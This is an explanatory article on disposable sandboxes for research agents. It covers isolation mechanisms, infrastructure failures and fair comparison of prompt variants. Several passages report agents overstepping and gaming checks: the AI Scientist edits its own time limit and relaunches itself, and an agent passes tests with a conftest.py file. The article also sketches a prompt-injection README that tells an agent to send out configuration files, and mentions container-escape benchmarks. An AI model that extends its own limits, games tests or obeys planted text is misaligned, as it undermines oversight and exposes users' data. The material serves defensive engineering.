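# Ephemeral sandboxes for running untrusted agent-written code and comparing model or prompt variants

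## What a disposable sandbox is and why research agents need one

An ephemeral sandbox is an isolated computing environment that software creates for one run of an AI agent and deletes afterwards. It suits computational research agents, which are language models that repeatedly write code, run it and read the output until they have carried out an experiment, analysed a dataset or reproduced a published result. Usually nobody reads that code before it runs, so the sandbox limits what it can damage or reach. The sandbox also gives every run the same starting state, so that a team can compare two models, or two versions of a prompt, without anything left over from one run affecting another.

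Suppose a team has collected 200 published computational results, each with its data and a description of the method. An agent must reproduce each result, and a run succeeds if the number it reports agrees with the published one within a tolerance that the team fixed beforehand. The team has two prompts. Prompt A states the task. Prompt B states the task and adds an instruction to rerun the whole analysis from the raw data before reporting. The model and everything else stay the same, and the team wants to know whether B beats A. With one attempt per prompt at each task, that makes 400 runs in 400 sandboxes. (How big a gap between the prompts would be convincing is a question for statistics.)

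### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its prompts and tools and carries out its tool calls. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a short algorithm in which the model has one tool to run any terminal command, one to create and edit files, and one to signal that the work is finished. At each turn, the model generates a tool call from the prompt and the history so far. The scaffold executes the call in the sandbox and adds the call and its output to the history. The loop ends when the model calls the finishing tool or reaches a maximum number of turns. The scaffold then collects the answer from a file agreed in advance.

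Scaffolds differ in what they pass back to the model, so the same model would work from different information in another scaffold. In *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents analyse a synthetic biobank, the scaffold runs the last block of code in the model's reply. It then returns whether the code ran or failed, the output and error messages, a list of the files in the working directory, and the remaining budget and turns. It limits each reply to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), or to 8,000 for two smaller models. It also keeps only the code from earlier replies, so the model no longer sees the rest of what it wrote.

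Teams accept the risk of letting a model run code because it can make the model more capable. Cheng and colleagues gave seven models a plain Linux environment with internet access and no extra training, and six did better at mathematics than with text alone. GPT-5 rose from 87.8 to 97.9, while the smallest model lost 13.5 points. In one chemistry task, a model given only compound names installed a Java runtime and a library that converts chemical names into structures, which it could not have done if limited to a fixed list of harmless commands.

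### Kernels, containers and images

A process is a running program with its own memory. It can use the disk or the network only by sending requests, known as system calls, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks whether each request is allowed and, if so, carries it out.

A container is a group of processes with its own view of the machine, including its own files, process list and network connections, if any. All containers on a machine share the kernel of that machine, called the host, and one flaw in the kernel can be enough to let code escape. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on computer clusters, gives this as the reason for isolating generated code with more than a standard container. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software and runs an operating system with its own kernel. Docker's documentation page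 *Isolation layers* describes a setup in which each coding agent gets its own small virtual machine, called a microVM.

Containers and virtual machines both start from an image, which is a stored file system with software installed. Starting a container leaves the image unchanged, so hundreds of containers can start from one copy. An image has a name and a digest. Its publisher can later reassign the name to new content, but the digest is a hash of the content, so it identifies exactly one version.

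"Sandbox" describes a purpose, which any of these mechanisms can serve. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the most common pattern is to run each attempt in a fresh container created from a known image, then destroy the container. The research agent in *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) works this way, giving every experiment its own container with 8 GB of memory and, by default, five to ten minutes to run. People also use the word loosely, so it helps to check what a given tool means by it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Claude Code has an operating-system-level sandbox that the user must switch on. It also found that OpenCode had no isolation, and that "sandbox" in its source code meant a separate working copy of the project's files.

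### Where the harm comes from

"Untrusted" means that nobody has reviewed the code and that it could do harm. It doesn't imply that the model is suspect. Review is hardly practical because agents can run code so often. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on confining agent code under Linux, describes a single task that installs packages, runs tests and executes generated scripts dozens of times a minute.

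Much of the harm comes from plain error. *The AI Scientist* (2024), published in August by Sakana AI and academic collaborators, describes a system that took machine learning ideas through experiments to a finished paper. The system ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers reported "minimal direct sandboxing". In one run, it added a command to its experiment file that launched the file again, and the processes multiplied until someone intervened. In another, it changed the code to save a copy of the model at every training step, which used nearly a terabyte of storage. With caps on processes and storage, both runs would simply have failed.

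AutoResearchClaw also screens the code. It parses each program before running it and rejects any that call certain functions, including the usual ones for starting other programs. On its own, such a filter would probably have caught the relaunch but not the terabyte of saved models, since research code normally saves models.

Somebody may also cause harm deliberately, by planting instructions in material the agent reads. Papers, data files and the documentation of other people's software all reach the model as text, alongside the researcher's own instructions. The model can follow a sentence in a file as if the researcher had written it, which is called prompt injection. Suppose one of the 200 published results comes with a README file, and somebody has added a line telling users to send the contents of the configuration folder to a given address before running the analysis, so that the maintainers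 can check their version. An agent that complies will write the upload command itself. *Sandlock* describes the danger as arising when untrusted text, private data and a way of sending data out are all present together. Research agents can hardly avoid untrusted text, so the sandbox has to withhold private data, a way of sending data out, or both.

That README is invented, but *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a fairly similar real episode. It involved no attacker, and the result was wrong labels rather than a stolen password, but a model was again misled by text it read. One model was writing programming puzzles and a second was labelling them by the skills they required. The first model began adding comments at the top of its code that falsely listed extra skills as required, and the second copied those skills into its labels. The researchers fixed this by removing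 the comments before the second model saw the code.

Software that the agent installs can also be malicious. LiteLLM, a Python package that connects programs to many companies' language models, has more than 95 million downloads a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026). On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two versions with hidden code to collect credentials, spread across clusters and install back doors. The files it gathered included command histories, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, according to the software developer Willison (2026). He thought the attackers had probably stolen publishing access to the package through an earlier compromise of a security scanner that the LiteLLM project used.

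An agent can install LiteLLM without choosing it, because the package is a dependency of everything from basic scripts to advanced coding agents, according to the security company Trend Micro. Trend Micro also explained that the attack came to light because a bug in the malware started new processes without end and crashed the host machine. The AI Scientist's accident looked the same, which suggests that symptoms reveal little about whether code is careless or hostile. In a fresh sandbox with no credentials, the malware could have stolen little, and deleting the sandbox would have removed the back door, provided that the code had not already spread.

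The remaining source of harm is an agent that takes an unwanted route to its goal. A notorious example comes from the AI Scientist, whose researchers had set time limits on its experiments. In some runs that went over the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend it, when the researchers would have wanted it to make the experiment faster. Sakana AI listed this among the system's "bloopers". The original report describes an attempted edit rather than an escape, and the system had very little confinement to escape from.

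Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* quotes Jimmy Koppel, the only person its author could find who had looked into the AI Scientist case in depth. Koppel objects that the AI Scientist used a coding tool that shows the model an error and asks for a fix. If the error is a time-out, removing the time-out is the obvious fix, so there is no need to suppose that the system was trying to get more resources. He seems right about the motive, but this makes little difference to the person running the experiment, because a time limit is only useful if the agent's edits cannot change it. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) covers a later system for research with human participants. Its coding agent can adjust its own time-out, but only up to a hard ceiling, which is a sensible compromise.

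This matters even when nothing breaks. In the 200 tasks, prompt B tells the agent to repeat the analysis before reporting, so its runs will reach the time limit more often than prompt A's. If agents can extend the limit, B may win because its runs used more computing time, and the team will credit the wording of the prompt instead.

### Three axes of isolation

The AI Scientist's developers recommended containers, limits on storage, and no internet access apart from one database of academic papers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a more general scheme. In UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which accompanies its open-source testing framework Inspect, isolation has three axes:

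- Tooling: which tools the model can use, and whether it can execute code at all.
- Host: what prevents the model from escaping the sandbox or compromising the machine underneath.
- Network: which outside systems, the internet included, the model can interact with.

A team sets each axis according to the risk. The reproduction agent needs broad tooling because its job requires running code. It may need no network access if the team copies the data in beforehand. The strength of the host barrier should depend on what else the machine holds and how capable the model is. When UK AISI released the toolkit, it gave accidental damage to infrastructure as its main concern, though by then it was also running tests that measure whether an agent can break out.

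A setting on one axis does not apply to the others. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, and some tools run entirely outside it. Blocking the container's network therefore does not disable the web search tool, according to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, the framework's documentation. A team that wants its agent offline also has to remove that tool.

### Containment and equal starting conditions

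*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around models, links limiting damage with reproducibility: when each task has its own network restrictions, resource quota and copy of the file system, one execution cannot contaminate another. Suppose both prompts in the running example used one long-lived machine and A went first. A's run on task 17 spends twenty minutes repairing a broken library and leaves a half-finished results file behind. B's run on the same task starts with the library working and the file already there, so B scores better for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Inspect avoids this by giving every sample (its term for a single test item) a separate sandbox, even when the whole set shares one configuration.

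Containing untrusted code and comparing variants fairly need separate checks, because a sandbox can do either one and fail at the other. Both failures are possible with setups described in Inspect's documentation. If the team lets Inspect generate the configuration file, the container has no network access, so the code is contained in that respect. But the default image is named python:3.12-bookworm, and its publisher can point that name at a newer image. If the team runs prompt A this week and prompt B next month on a machine that fetches the image afresh, the two prompts may be tested with different software, and the team couldn't tell from the scores.

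Suppose the team fixes this by writing its own configuration file that specifies the image by its digest. All 400 runs now start from the same image. But the team's file replaces the one Inspect would have generated, which included a line blocking network access, and Docker allows outbound connections by default. Unless the team adds that line to its own file, any of the runs can send files to any address on the internet.

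## How a sandbox is created, used and deleted

The run of prompt B on task 17, one of the 400 runs, needs two sandboxes, one for the agent to work in and one for testing what the agent produced. The team's software chooses an image, requests the first sandbox and waits until that sandbox responds. It then copies in the task, runs the agent's commands, copies out the result, tests it in the second sandbox and deletes both sandboxes.

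These steps are easy to do once but harder to do thousands of times an hour. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, gives a detailed account of what goes wrong. It describes a service that supplies sandboxes for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and the training program strengthens whatever scored well. In two weeks the service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs, or about 26,000 each. The tasks were bugs in Python projects, with tests that a correct fix should pass. A reproduction agent returns a number instead of a bug fix, but its sandboxes go through the same stages. Yan and colleagues built the service they were measuring, which is a reason for caution about their comparisons with competitors. They also list 41 operating problems, many of which they caused themselves, and that list is probably the most useful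 part of the paper for anyone building something smaller.

### From image to first command

Sandman runs on Kubernetes, software that distributes containers over a cluster of machines. Each sandbox is a pod, the Kubernetes unit of one or more containers that share a network address. The request for a pod specifies an image, and specifying it by digest fixes the content and saves time. On Amazon's cluster, a request that gives only a tag forces a check with the registry, the server that stores images. If the request gives a digest, a machine that already holds that image skips the check. Even an image specified by digest can expire from the registry. In some earlier benchmark runs at Amazon, a base image had expired, and no sandbox could start until the team rebuilt it. A team that may want to repeat its comparison next year should keep its own copy of the image.

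Downloading the image often takes longer than all the other steps of creating a sandbox combined. In Yan and colleagues' records, the median sandbox took 17.4 seconds to create when the machine had to download the image and 4.1 seconds when the machine already had it. The images were between 1.3 and 8.4 GB compressed. The comparison was not randomized, but the gap persisted when the researchers compared sandboxes that used the same image, or sandboxes created on the same machine.

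If the reproduction team runs all of prompt A's attempts before prompt B's, A's runs download the images and B's runs reuse them. A then has less time to work if the time limit for a run includes creating the sandbox. Downloading all the images beforehand avoids this. Inspect has a step for this that runs once per configuration before any task begins, according to *Sandboxes*, UK AISI's guide for people who write new sandbox types. NVIDIA's evaluation software also downloads images in bulk before it starts. On a cluster, every machine that might host a run needs its own copy.

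A request for a sandbox can fail even when the cluster has plenty of free processors. Each request passes through shared services that approve it, choose a machine and assign a network address. Demand on these services is very uneven. In one group of Amazon's training runs, requests averaged 1.8 a second but reached 132 in one second when two runs started together. On another occasion, an evaluation that sent its requests as fast as it could disrupted the approval service for other people's jobs as well.

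Sandman therefore limits how quickly each client sends requests. In a test with 10,000 requests from 16 client programs, half the sandboxes were usable after 116 seconds and all of them after 308. Yan and colleagues put the same load on Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, an open-source manager for such environments. With default settings, it delivered 1,124 of the 10,000 sandboxes. Automatic retries raised that to 6,459, and adding a limit on the request rate raised it to 10,000. The best configuration, which also spread the sandboxes over more machines, took 547 seconds. These results are good evidence for limiting the request rate but weaker evidence that Sandman is faster, since most configurations ran only once and Sandman had received more tuning. In repeated tests without network protections, full delivery took 237 to 282 seconds with Sandman and 259 to 301 with Agent Sandbox, so the ranges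 overlapped.

When Kubernetes placed 1,000 sandboxes by its default rules, up to 65 landed on one machine and 254 failed to get a network address on the first attempt. None failed when each machine had at most three, but each setup was tested only once, on a shared cluster. A team with 400 runs on one computer is unlikely to have these problems. By default, Inspect runs at most two Docker sandboxes per processor at a time.

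After creating a sandbox, the software has to check that it works. Sandman mounts a small program into every sandbox to run commands and to read and write files. It hands the sandbox over only after Kubernetes has reported it ready and this program has responded to a health check. Both must happen within a time limit that includes the download. In one check with a 120-second limit, 9 of 280 tasks ended without a verdict. Scoring them as wrong answers would have penalised whichever agent was given them first.

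Next, Inspect copies the task's files into the sandbox and runs a setup script if there is one. For task 17, the files are the data and the description of the method. The published number stays outside the sandbox so that the agent can't read the answer instead of reproducing it. Mistakes at this stage tend to be mundane. In another team's evaluation on Amazon's service, for example, a job-wide setting overrode the working directory that individual tasks had specified.

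### Carrying out the agent's commands

The agent can now run commands. Sandman keeps one command shell open for the life of the sandbox, so the working directory and any background processes persist between commands.

The worst faults at this stage are silent ones, because the agent acts on whatever the sandbox returns. Yan and colleagues found that the version of their program used in all four groups of training runs could report a failed command as a success if the message carrying the result arrived in two pieces. When they recreated the fault, the program reported all 200 failing commands as successes. Their records don't show how often this happened in training. The file editor also read at most 2,000 lines of a file and wrote back only those lines. In a test, 408 edits deleted 655,315 lines this way.

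Inspect has a milder version of the same problem, though it's a documented limit and not a bug. If a command prints more than 10 MB, the built-in sandboxes keep only the last part of the output and still report success. UK AISI recommends writing large output to a file and then reading it, since reading a file over the file-read limit raises an error. Such faults affect variants unequally, because prompt B's longer runs will print more and exceed the limit more often.

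A timeout can mean that the command ran past its deadline, which is usually the agent's fault, or that the sandbox never responded, which isn't. UK AISI's Inspect now attaches a reason to the error where the sandbox software can supply one, so a scorer can count overruns as wrong answers and set aside unresponsive sandboxes as infrastructure failures. Before this change, scorers that marked overruns as wrong also marked every other timeout as wrong.

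Retrying a command after a timeout can run it twice. For example, if the agent's command appends a row to a results file and the reply gets lost, a retry appends the row again. Inspect's Docker sandbox may retry when it gets no reply, though callers can turn this off. Sandman sends each command once.

A sandbox spends most of its life waiting for the model's next action. In sampled traces from two of the four groups of training runs, this waiting took up 74–91% of a sandbox's lifetime. The sandbox has to keep its place meanwhile because its files and processes must survive until the next command, although saving a snapshot and restoring it later is a way around this. In a separate sample, 198 sandboxes used an average of 10.5% of the processor capacity and 1.9% of the memory they had reserved. Amazon can tolerate the waste because sandboxes are cheap compared with the GPUs that run the model.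 Yan and colleagues estimate their cost at 1.7–4.0% of the GPU bill.

### Where the agent loop runs

Inspect usually keeps the agent loop outside the sandbox. UK AISI gives security as one reason, because everything that happens in the sandbox then starts with a command that Inspect sent. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* recommends a similar division. Login details, billing, audit logs and the state needed for recovery stay on trusted machines, and the sandbox receives only narrow credentials. If a sandbox crashes, the record of what the agent did is still available.

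The boundary isn't perfect, because output from the sandbox has to come back through it. UK AISI has said that sandboxed agents may in future try injection attacks against Inspect's own Python code. The loop should therefore treat everything it receives as untrusted data and never execute it.

Some agents can't easily be split this way. Claude Code and Codex CLI run their own agent loops and are designed to run on the same machine as the files they edit. Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE*, a package for testing such programs, runs them inside the sandbox and redirects their model requests to Inspect. The team can then compare the products people actually use and keep the model provider's API key outside the sandbox.

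But the loop now shares an environment with the code it launches. A careless command that kills all of a user's processes can also kill the loop, and a deliberate one could edit the loop's settings or logs. Moving the loop into the sandbox also doesn't confine the web search tool, which still runs at the model provider, according to *Agent Bridge*, UK AISI's documentation for this arrangement. OpenAI considers running the loop in the sandbox convenient for prototypes, but the reproduction team has little reason to do it, since it has written its own short loop and wants to compare two prompts.

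Another option is to give the agent and its environment separate sandboxes. The benchmark in *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The agent's program can affect the desktop only through the actions it is allowed, and it doesn't run on the tester's own machine. This setup suits a benchmark that accepts agents written by other people. It requires a second sandbox per run and a network connection between the two.

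To measure speed in the benchmark, Aggarwal and colleagues time the agent from when it receives its instruction until it finishes or reaches its limit. The timing excludes creation, setup and checking. They retry a run if the infrastructure fails, but if the agent fails, they end the run and score it.

They also found that a faster connection can make an agent slower. When they cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from the usual two to three seconds to between 2 and 28 milliseconds, screenshots sometimes showed the desktop before it had reacted. For GPT-6 Astra on a low reasoning setting, extra waiting and steps cancelled out the time saved. A research agent should be less sensitive to this, because a terminal command normally returns when it has finished. However, an agent that starts background jobs and checks on them could behave differently on a faster system.

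### The grading sandbox

When the agent stops, its sandbox may contain altered test settings, replaced packages and processes that are still running, which could make test results unreliable. Sandman's training program takes out only a patch, the list of changes relative to the original project. It applies the patch in a separate grading sandbox started from the same image, restores the official tests and runs them.

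A separate sandbox doesn't help if the patch itself contains the file that causes the problem. An earlier agent at Amazon got past the tests with a file called conftest.py, which pytest, the usual Python testing tool, loads automatically. Sandman now leaves test-configuration files out of the patch.

Extraction can also lose a correct answer. Some of Amazon's images already contained edits to the project, and these ended up in the patch alongside the agent's own. The patch then failed to apply in the grading sandbox, where the same edits were already present. In 165 of the 640 gradings in a validation run, the grader had to undo the image's edits before applying the patch. Without this step, those patches would have failed to apply and scored zero, regardless of the quality of the agent's work.

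The team can compare the reported number with the published one without a sandbox. To check whether the agent's script produces the reported number, the team has to rerun the script in a grading sandbox, because nobody has reviewed it. For task 17, that sandbox would start from the original image and data. If the script uses a statistics package that the agent installed while working, it will fail unless the package is also installed in the grading sandbox, so the task should require a list of everything the agent installed.

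The tests also need checking. Before training, Amazon's software confirms that a known correct patch passes and that an empty patch fails. The empty patch passed on two tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. In the training runs that Yan and colleagues examined for this problem, stricter tests showed that 19.0% to 22.9% of the successes recorded on those two tasks were wrong. The check took 0.06 to 0.14 hours of sandbox time per task. The reproduction team can run the same check by giving its grader the published number and then an empty answer.

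The check also has to use the time limit that will apply later. One Amazon grader stopped tests after the default 300 seconds because a caller had not set a limit, and known correct patches failed until the team raised the limit to 1,800 seconds. As with the agent's sandbox, a breakdown in the grading sandbox doesn't show whether the answer is correct. Sandman retries failures it recognises as infrastructure failures, and the training program draws a new attempt if the retries give no verdict.

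### Why deletion is hard

In Kubernetes' short example for Agent Sandbox, a Python program creates a sandbox, runs one command and terminates the sandbox in a block that runs even if the command fails. This works as long as the program is still running and has a record of the sandbox.

A cancelled request can break the second condition. Suppose the cluster accepts and records a request for a sandbox, but the caller reaches its time limit and stops waiting before the sandbox is ready. The caller has nothing to delete because it never received a sandbox, yet the cluster still finds a machine, downloads the image and starts one. Meanwhile the caller tries again and creates another. Under heavy load this can become a cycle, because abandoned sandboxes occupy machines and make further requests more likely to time out.

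In one of Amazon's stress tests, the managing software deleted 7,612 of the 13,516 sandboxes created for agents. The other 5,904 remained until Kubernetes removed them when the job ended. Agents may still have been using up to 1,723 of those, so at least 4,181 were surplus. Yan and colleagues calculate that the episode wasted at most 974 to 1,347 hours of GPU time, depending on the estimation method.

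Two other faults have the same result. The cluster may record the request to create a sandbox and then return an error, so the caller proceeds as if no sandbox exists. The instruction to delete a sandbox, or the reply to it, may also get lost in transit.

Sandman keeps one component responsible for each sandbox after the caller has gone. That component waits for creation to finish, then either deletes the sandbox or keeps it for a later request. Every request carries a unique identifier. After an error, the component looks for a sandbox with the expected name and deletes it only if the identifier matches. An alternative design, which deleted by name after any error, deleted somebody else's sandbox in all 40 tests with a name conflict. Sandman repeats each deletion until the cluster confirms it. As a final safeguard, each sandbox records the training program's pod as its owner, so Kubernetes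 removes the sandbox once that pod is gone.

After these changes, 25 trials with deliberately induced failures on the real cluster left nothing behind. In another test, the testers sent each system 300 requests to create sandboxes and cancelled most of them at random moments. Sandman and Agent Sandbox left nothing behind, while OpenSandbox, another open-source system, left sandboxes running for 191 of 215 cancelled requests. The testers had set OpenSandbox's sandboxes to expire after four hours instead of the default ten minutes. A short expiry time is a simple protection that any team can use, as long as it exceeds the longest legitimate run. Sandman doesn't regularly search for ownerless sandboxes, so a kind of leak its developers haven't anticipated could still go unnoticed.

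Inspect deletes each sandbox after its task and tries again once all tasks have finished. It also offers a manual command in case someone interrupts both attempts. Meridian Labs' package for running Inspect on the cloud service Modal gives every sandbox the same tag, and the manual command terminates everything with that tag. On a shared account, that would presumably include a colleague's unfinished experiment. Inspect can also keep sandboxes so that someone can examine them after a failure. Someone should keep track of these and delete them later, because a forgotten sandbox costs money and keeps running whatever the agent started in it.

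### Fresh, prewarmed or reused

If creating and deleting sandboxes is this much trouble, a team may be tempted to keep some ready or reuse them. The time this could save depends on the length of the run. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) timed the same fixed sequences of commands on single containers, hosted sandboxes, containers managed by Kubernetes and cloud virtual machines. They included the time spent creating each environment, waiting for it to be ready, running the commands and coordinating the work, but not the model's thinking time. For a trivial task, the slowest system took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest. When the task included copying a project, applying a fix and running tests, the times for the cloud virtual machine and the hosted sandbox differed by a factor of only about 1.9.

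The fastest system took 23.4 seconds to run a sequence of 150 commands, and the slowest took 42.5. Graviet and colleagues emphasise that over a million such sequences, the difference adds up to 5,316 hours of machine time. Over 400 sequences, it adds up to a little more than two hours, and the elapsed time is shorter because runs overlap. The researchers work at Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, the type that started fastest in their tests. They warn that the absolute times depend on their set-up.

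Prewarming means starting sandboxes before anyone asks for them. In three pairs of training runs at Amazon, it cut the typical wait for a grading sandbox from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 but raised the processor time reserved for sandboxes, including idle time, to 2.46 times the level without it. It is unclear whether prewarming made training faster. Training steps after the first were 8.7 seconds shorter on average with prewarming, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 38.4 seconds shorter to 21.0 seconds longer. Yan and colleagues estimate from recorded requests that removing idle sandboxes after 5 minutes instead of 35 would have halved the idle time and still served at least about 95% of requests.

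A prewarmed sandbox has never run anything, so it adds no risk of leftovers from an earlier run, but it can serve only its own image. If each of the 200 reproduction tasks has its own image, the team would have to keep 200 sandboxes idle to serve just two runs of each task. A pool that is too small can be slower than no pool. In another Amazon experiment, with a pool of at most 32 sandboxes and slow replenishment, about half the gradings had to wait for a new sandbox, and their median wait was 38.6 seconds.

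Reusing a sandbox is riskier because cleaning it can miss changes. For programming tasks, the natural way to clean a sandbox is to reset the project with git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. One git command restores tracked files to their original content, and another deletes untracked files. Neither command removes packages installed elsewhere on the system, reverts settings changed in the home directory or stops processes that are still running. If one agent's code replaces a numerical library with an older version, the next agent's code will run on that older version even though the project folder looks clean.

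Sandman's checked reuse, an option for grading sandboxes, records a baseline when the sandbox is created. The baseline covers the things that the developers had seen tests change:

- the project, including git's own settings and the scripts git runs automatically
- installed packages
- selected files in system, home and temporary directories
- environment variables and the time zone
- running processes

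After each grading, the software compares the sandbox's current state with the baseline. It restores whatever differs, and if that fails, it deletes the sandbox. It reuses a sandbox at most eight times, and immediately deletes any sandbox that produces a different verdict from an earlier one on the same patch and tests.

To test this, Yan and colleagues graded real patches 787 times with each method, planting leftovers between gradings. A plain git reset gave 64 wrong outcomes, including all 60 gradings that followed deliberate contamination, while checked reuse gave none. The same people chose the contamination and wrote the check, so the result mostly concerns leftovers they could think of. By default, the check skips shared memory and the more deeply nested files in installed packages. It also can't correct a baseline that was wrong from the start. One sandbox was faulty before its first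 use and returned four incorrect scores of zero, three of them after reuse.

Checked reuse reduced the number of sandboxes created per grading by 29% compared with prewarmed sandboxes used once. But reused sandboxes sit idle between uses, and when the researchers replayed eight recorded workloads, creating grading sandboxes on demand used the fewest sandbox-hours. The check required a fresh sandbox in only 8 of 64,199 cases on SWE-bench Verified, but in 23.7% of cases on SWE-Gym, another set of programming tasks, where testing often rebuilt files.

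Amazon creates sandboxes on demand by default and leaves both alternatives as options. According to its *Sandbox Execution* documentation, EvalScope, another evaluation tool, keeps a pool of long-lived sandboxes for benchmarks in which the model writes a short function, but creates one sandbox per task for agents. Starting a sandbox could easily take longer than testing a short function. The reproduction agent will work for many minutes on each task, so a few seconds' delay at the start is worth accepting to be sure that nothing from prompt A's run remains when prompt B runs.

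## What separates the code from the host machine

On task 17, the agent's script opens data.csv, which requires a system call. Sandboxes differ mainly in what receives that call. In a container, it is the host's own kernel. In gVisor, it is an ordinary program that imitates Linux, and in a microVM, it is a second, complete kernel that belongs to the sandbox. This matters because untrusted code can make any request, including one designed to trigger a bug in whatever receives it.

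### Opening a file in a container

When the script opens data.csv, a library puts the number of the system call in one of the processor's registers and the memory address of the file name in another. It then executes an instruction that switches the processor into kernel mode, in which code can reach all of the machine's memory and devices. The host's kernel then applies the container's system-call filter, if there is one, finds the file, and checks that the process may read it. It returns a number that the script uses for later reads.

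A program outside any container follows the same route. The container consists of settings that the kernel stores with the process and checks along the way. Docker and Kubernetes usually use runc, a small program that applies these settings and then starts the container's first process.

Namespaces are the most basic of the settings, and PrivSec.dev's *Docker and OCI Hardening* describes Linux containers as "glorified namespaces at their core". Each namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something the whole machine normally shares. In task 17's mount namespace, for example, /data/data.csv is that task's copy, and no path leads to task 18's files. Other namespaces separate the process list, network connections and user accounts. With a user namespace, a process can be root, the account with full privileges, inside the container and an ordinary user outside it.

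Namespaces control what the code can find. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time it can use and how many processes it can run. They can also slow down disk traffic but can't limit the space files take up, so disk space needs a separate quota.

Root on Linux could traditionally do anything. Capabilities divide this power into several dozen permissions, such as configuring the network or setting the system clock, and a container normally gets only a few. Sandman uses this to protect its network rules. A setup container with permission to configure the network installs the rules and exits. The agent's container lacks that permission, so the agent can't remove the rules even though it runs as root.

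The system-call filter, seccomp, is a short program that runs at the start of each call and can refuse it. It receives the address of the file name but can't read the name stored there, so it can block a whole type of call but can't allow data.csv and refuse another file. Administrators can set permissions for individual files with mandatory access control, a further set of rules that apply even to root. NCC Group, a security company, lists mandatory access control among the features that restrict Linux containers.

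Docker applies a system-call filter by default. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) has to turn it off for one demonstration because it blocks the call that reads the kernel's log. Kubernetes applies no filter unless somebody configures one, and Sandman's sandboxes run without one. A team that moves its agent from Docker on a laptop to a Kubernetes cluster can therefore lose the filter without changing the image.

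A team that relies on a container has to trust the host's entire kernel, except the parts the filter makes unreachable. It also has to trust runc, the Docker or Kubernetes service that starts runc, and the team's own container settings.

### Opening it in gVisor

gVisor is an open-source user-space kernel. It intercepts the script's call before the host's kernel can carry it out, and handles the call in a program that has no kernel privileges. This program looks up data.csv in its own record of the sandbox's files, checks the permissions and returns a number that is valid only inside the sandbox. If it needs something from the host, it makes a separate request to the host's kernel. It can use only a small part of the full list of Linux system calls for this, and a filter blocks the rest.

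The team has to trust gVisor's code and the parts of the host's kernel that gVisor still uses. Code that exploits a bug in gVisor gains control of an ordinary process that is allowed to make few system calls, so it would normally need a second bug to reach the host.

In a guide on the gVisor project's own site, Perot and Chen run one agent as root and give another container every capability so that it can run Docker inside the sandbox. They explain that neither setting gives the code power over the host, because both take effect only inside gVisor. In a plain container, the host's kernel would apply the same settings, and granting every capability would remove much of the protection. A configuration that is safe with gVisor can therefore be dangerous without it, so a team that switches between gVisor and plain containers should review its settings.

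### Opening it in a microVM

A microVM uses a processor feature that lets a second kernel run in its own privileged mode, confined to the memory the host has assigned to it. The script's call goes to this guest kernel, which finds the file and checks the permissions much as the host's kernel does for a container. If data.csv is already in the sandbox's memory, the host is not involved. Otherwise the guest kernel requests the file's blocks by number from its virtual disk. The processor then switches back to the host, where the virtual machine monitor, a program that imitates the disk and other devices, fetches the blocks. Cloud Hypervisor and Amazon's Firecracker are two such monitors.

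The team has to trust the monitor, the processor, and the part of the host's kernel that manages virtual machines, but not the guest kernel. As Prasakis (2026) points out in *SideKernel*, if the agent's code takes over the guest kernel, that code is still inside the virtual machine and has to get past the monitor to reach the host. A microVM has few virtual devices, so there is less code in which to find a bug. Prasakis adds that security also depends on how well the design is implemented.

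Docker on a Mac runs all its containers inside one Linux virtual machine, so they share that machine's kernel. Code that escaped from a container would reach the other containers and any folders the user has shared with the virtual machine, but it would also have to escape the virtual machine to take over macOS.

### How much protection a container gives

MITRE, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, considers containers generally weaker than virtualization because a kernel typically has a larger attack surface than a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines.

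In February 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published guidance on building container images that include only trusted software, running containers securely and protecting the data they can reach (LexisNexis, 2024). A research agent's container doesn't hold only trusted software, because the agent writes and installs software that nobody has reviewed. A container should therefore not be the only barrier between an agent and anything valuable, however carefully the team built the image.

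*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) introduced a benchmark of containers with deliberately planted, known weaknesses, and a newer model saturated it within months. Because the weaknesses were planted, the scores don't measure how often a well-configured container fails. They also don't allow a comparison with microVMs, because the study didn't cover escapes from virtual machines. But the result does mean that a team can't count on a model lacking the skill to exploit a configuration mistake.

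MITRE notes that designers can combine containers and virtual machines. The reproduction team could rent one virtual machine from a cloud provider, run all its containers there and delete the machine at the end. Code that escaped from a container would have access to little besides the experiment, but it could still read or alter other runs and compromise the comparison. The agent loop, the published numbers and the key for the model provider should stay outside that machine.

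### Start-up, memory, compatibility and hardware

A microVM can start quickly, despite virtual machines' reputation for slowness, because starting from a snapshot skips most of the startup work. Yan and colleagues timed four systems, including Sandman, creating one sandbox at a time. The three that use containers had medians of 1.45, 2.18 and 2.46 seconds. CubeSandbox, an open-source system from Tencent that restores microVMs from snapshots, took 0.08 seconds.

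That comparison favours the microVM. The microVM had a quarter of a processor and 1 GB of memory, while the containers had a full processor and 2 GB. The container times also include the time Kubernetes took to choose a machine and assign a network address. So the result shows only that a separate kernel needn't make a sandbox slow to start.

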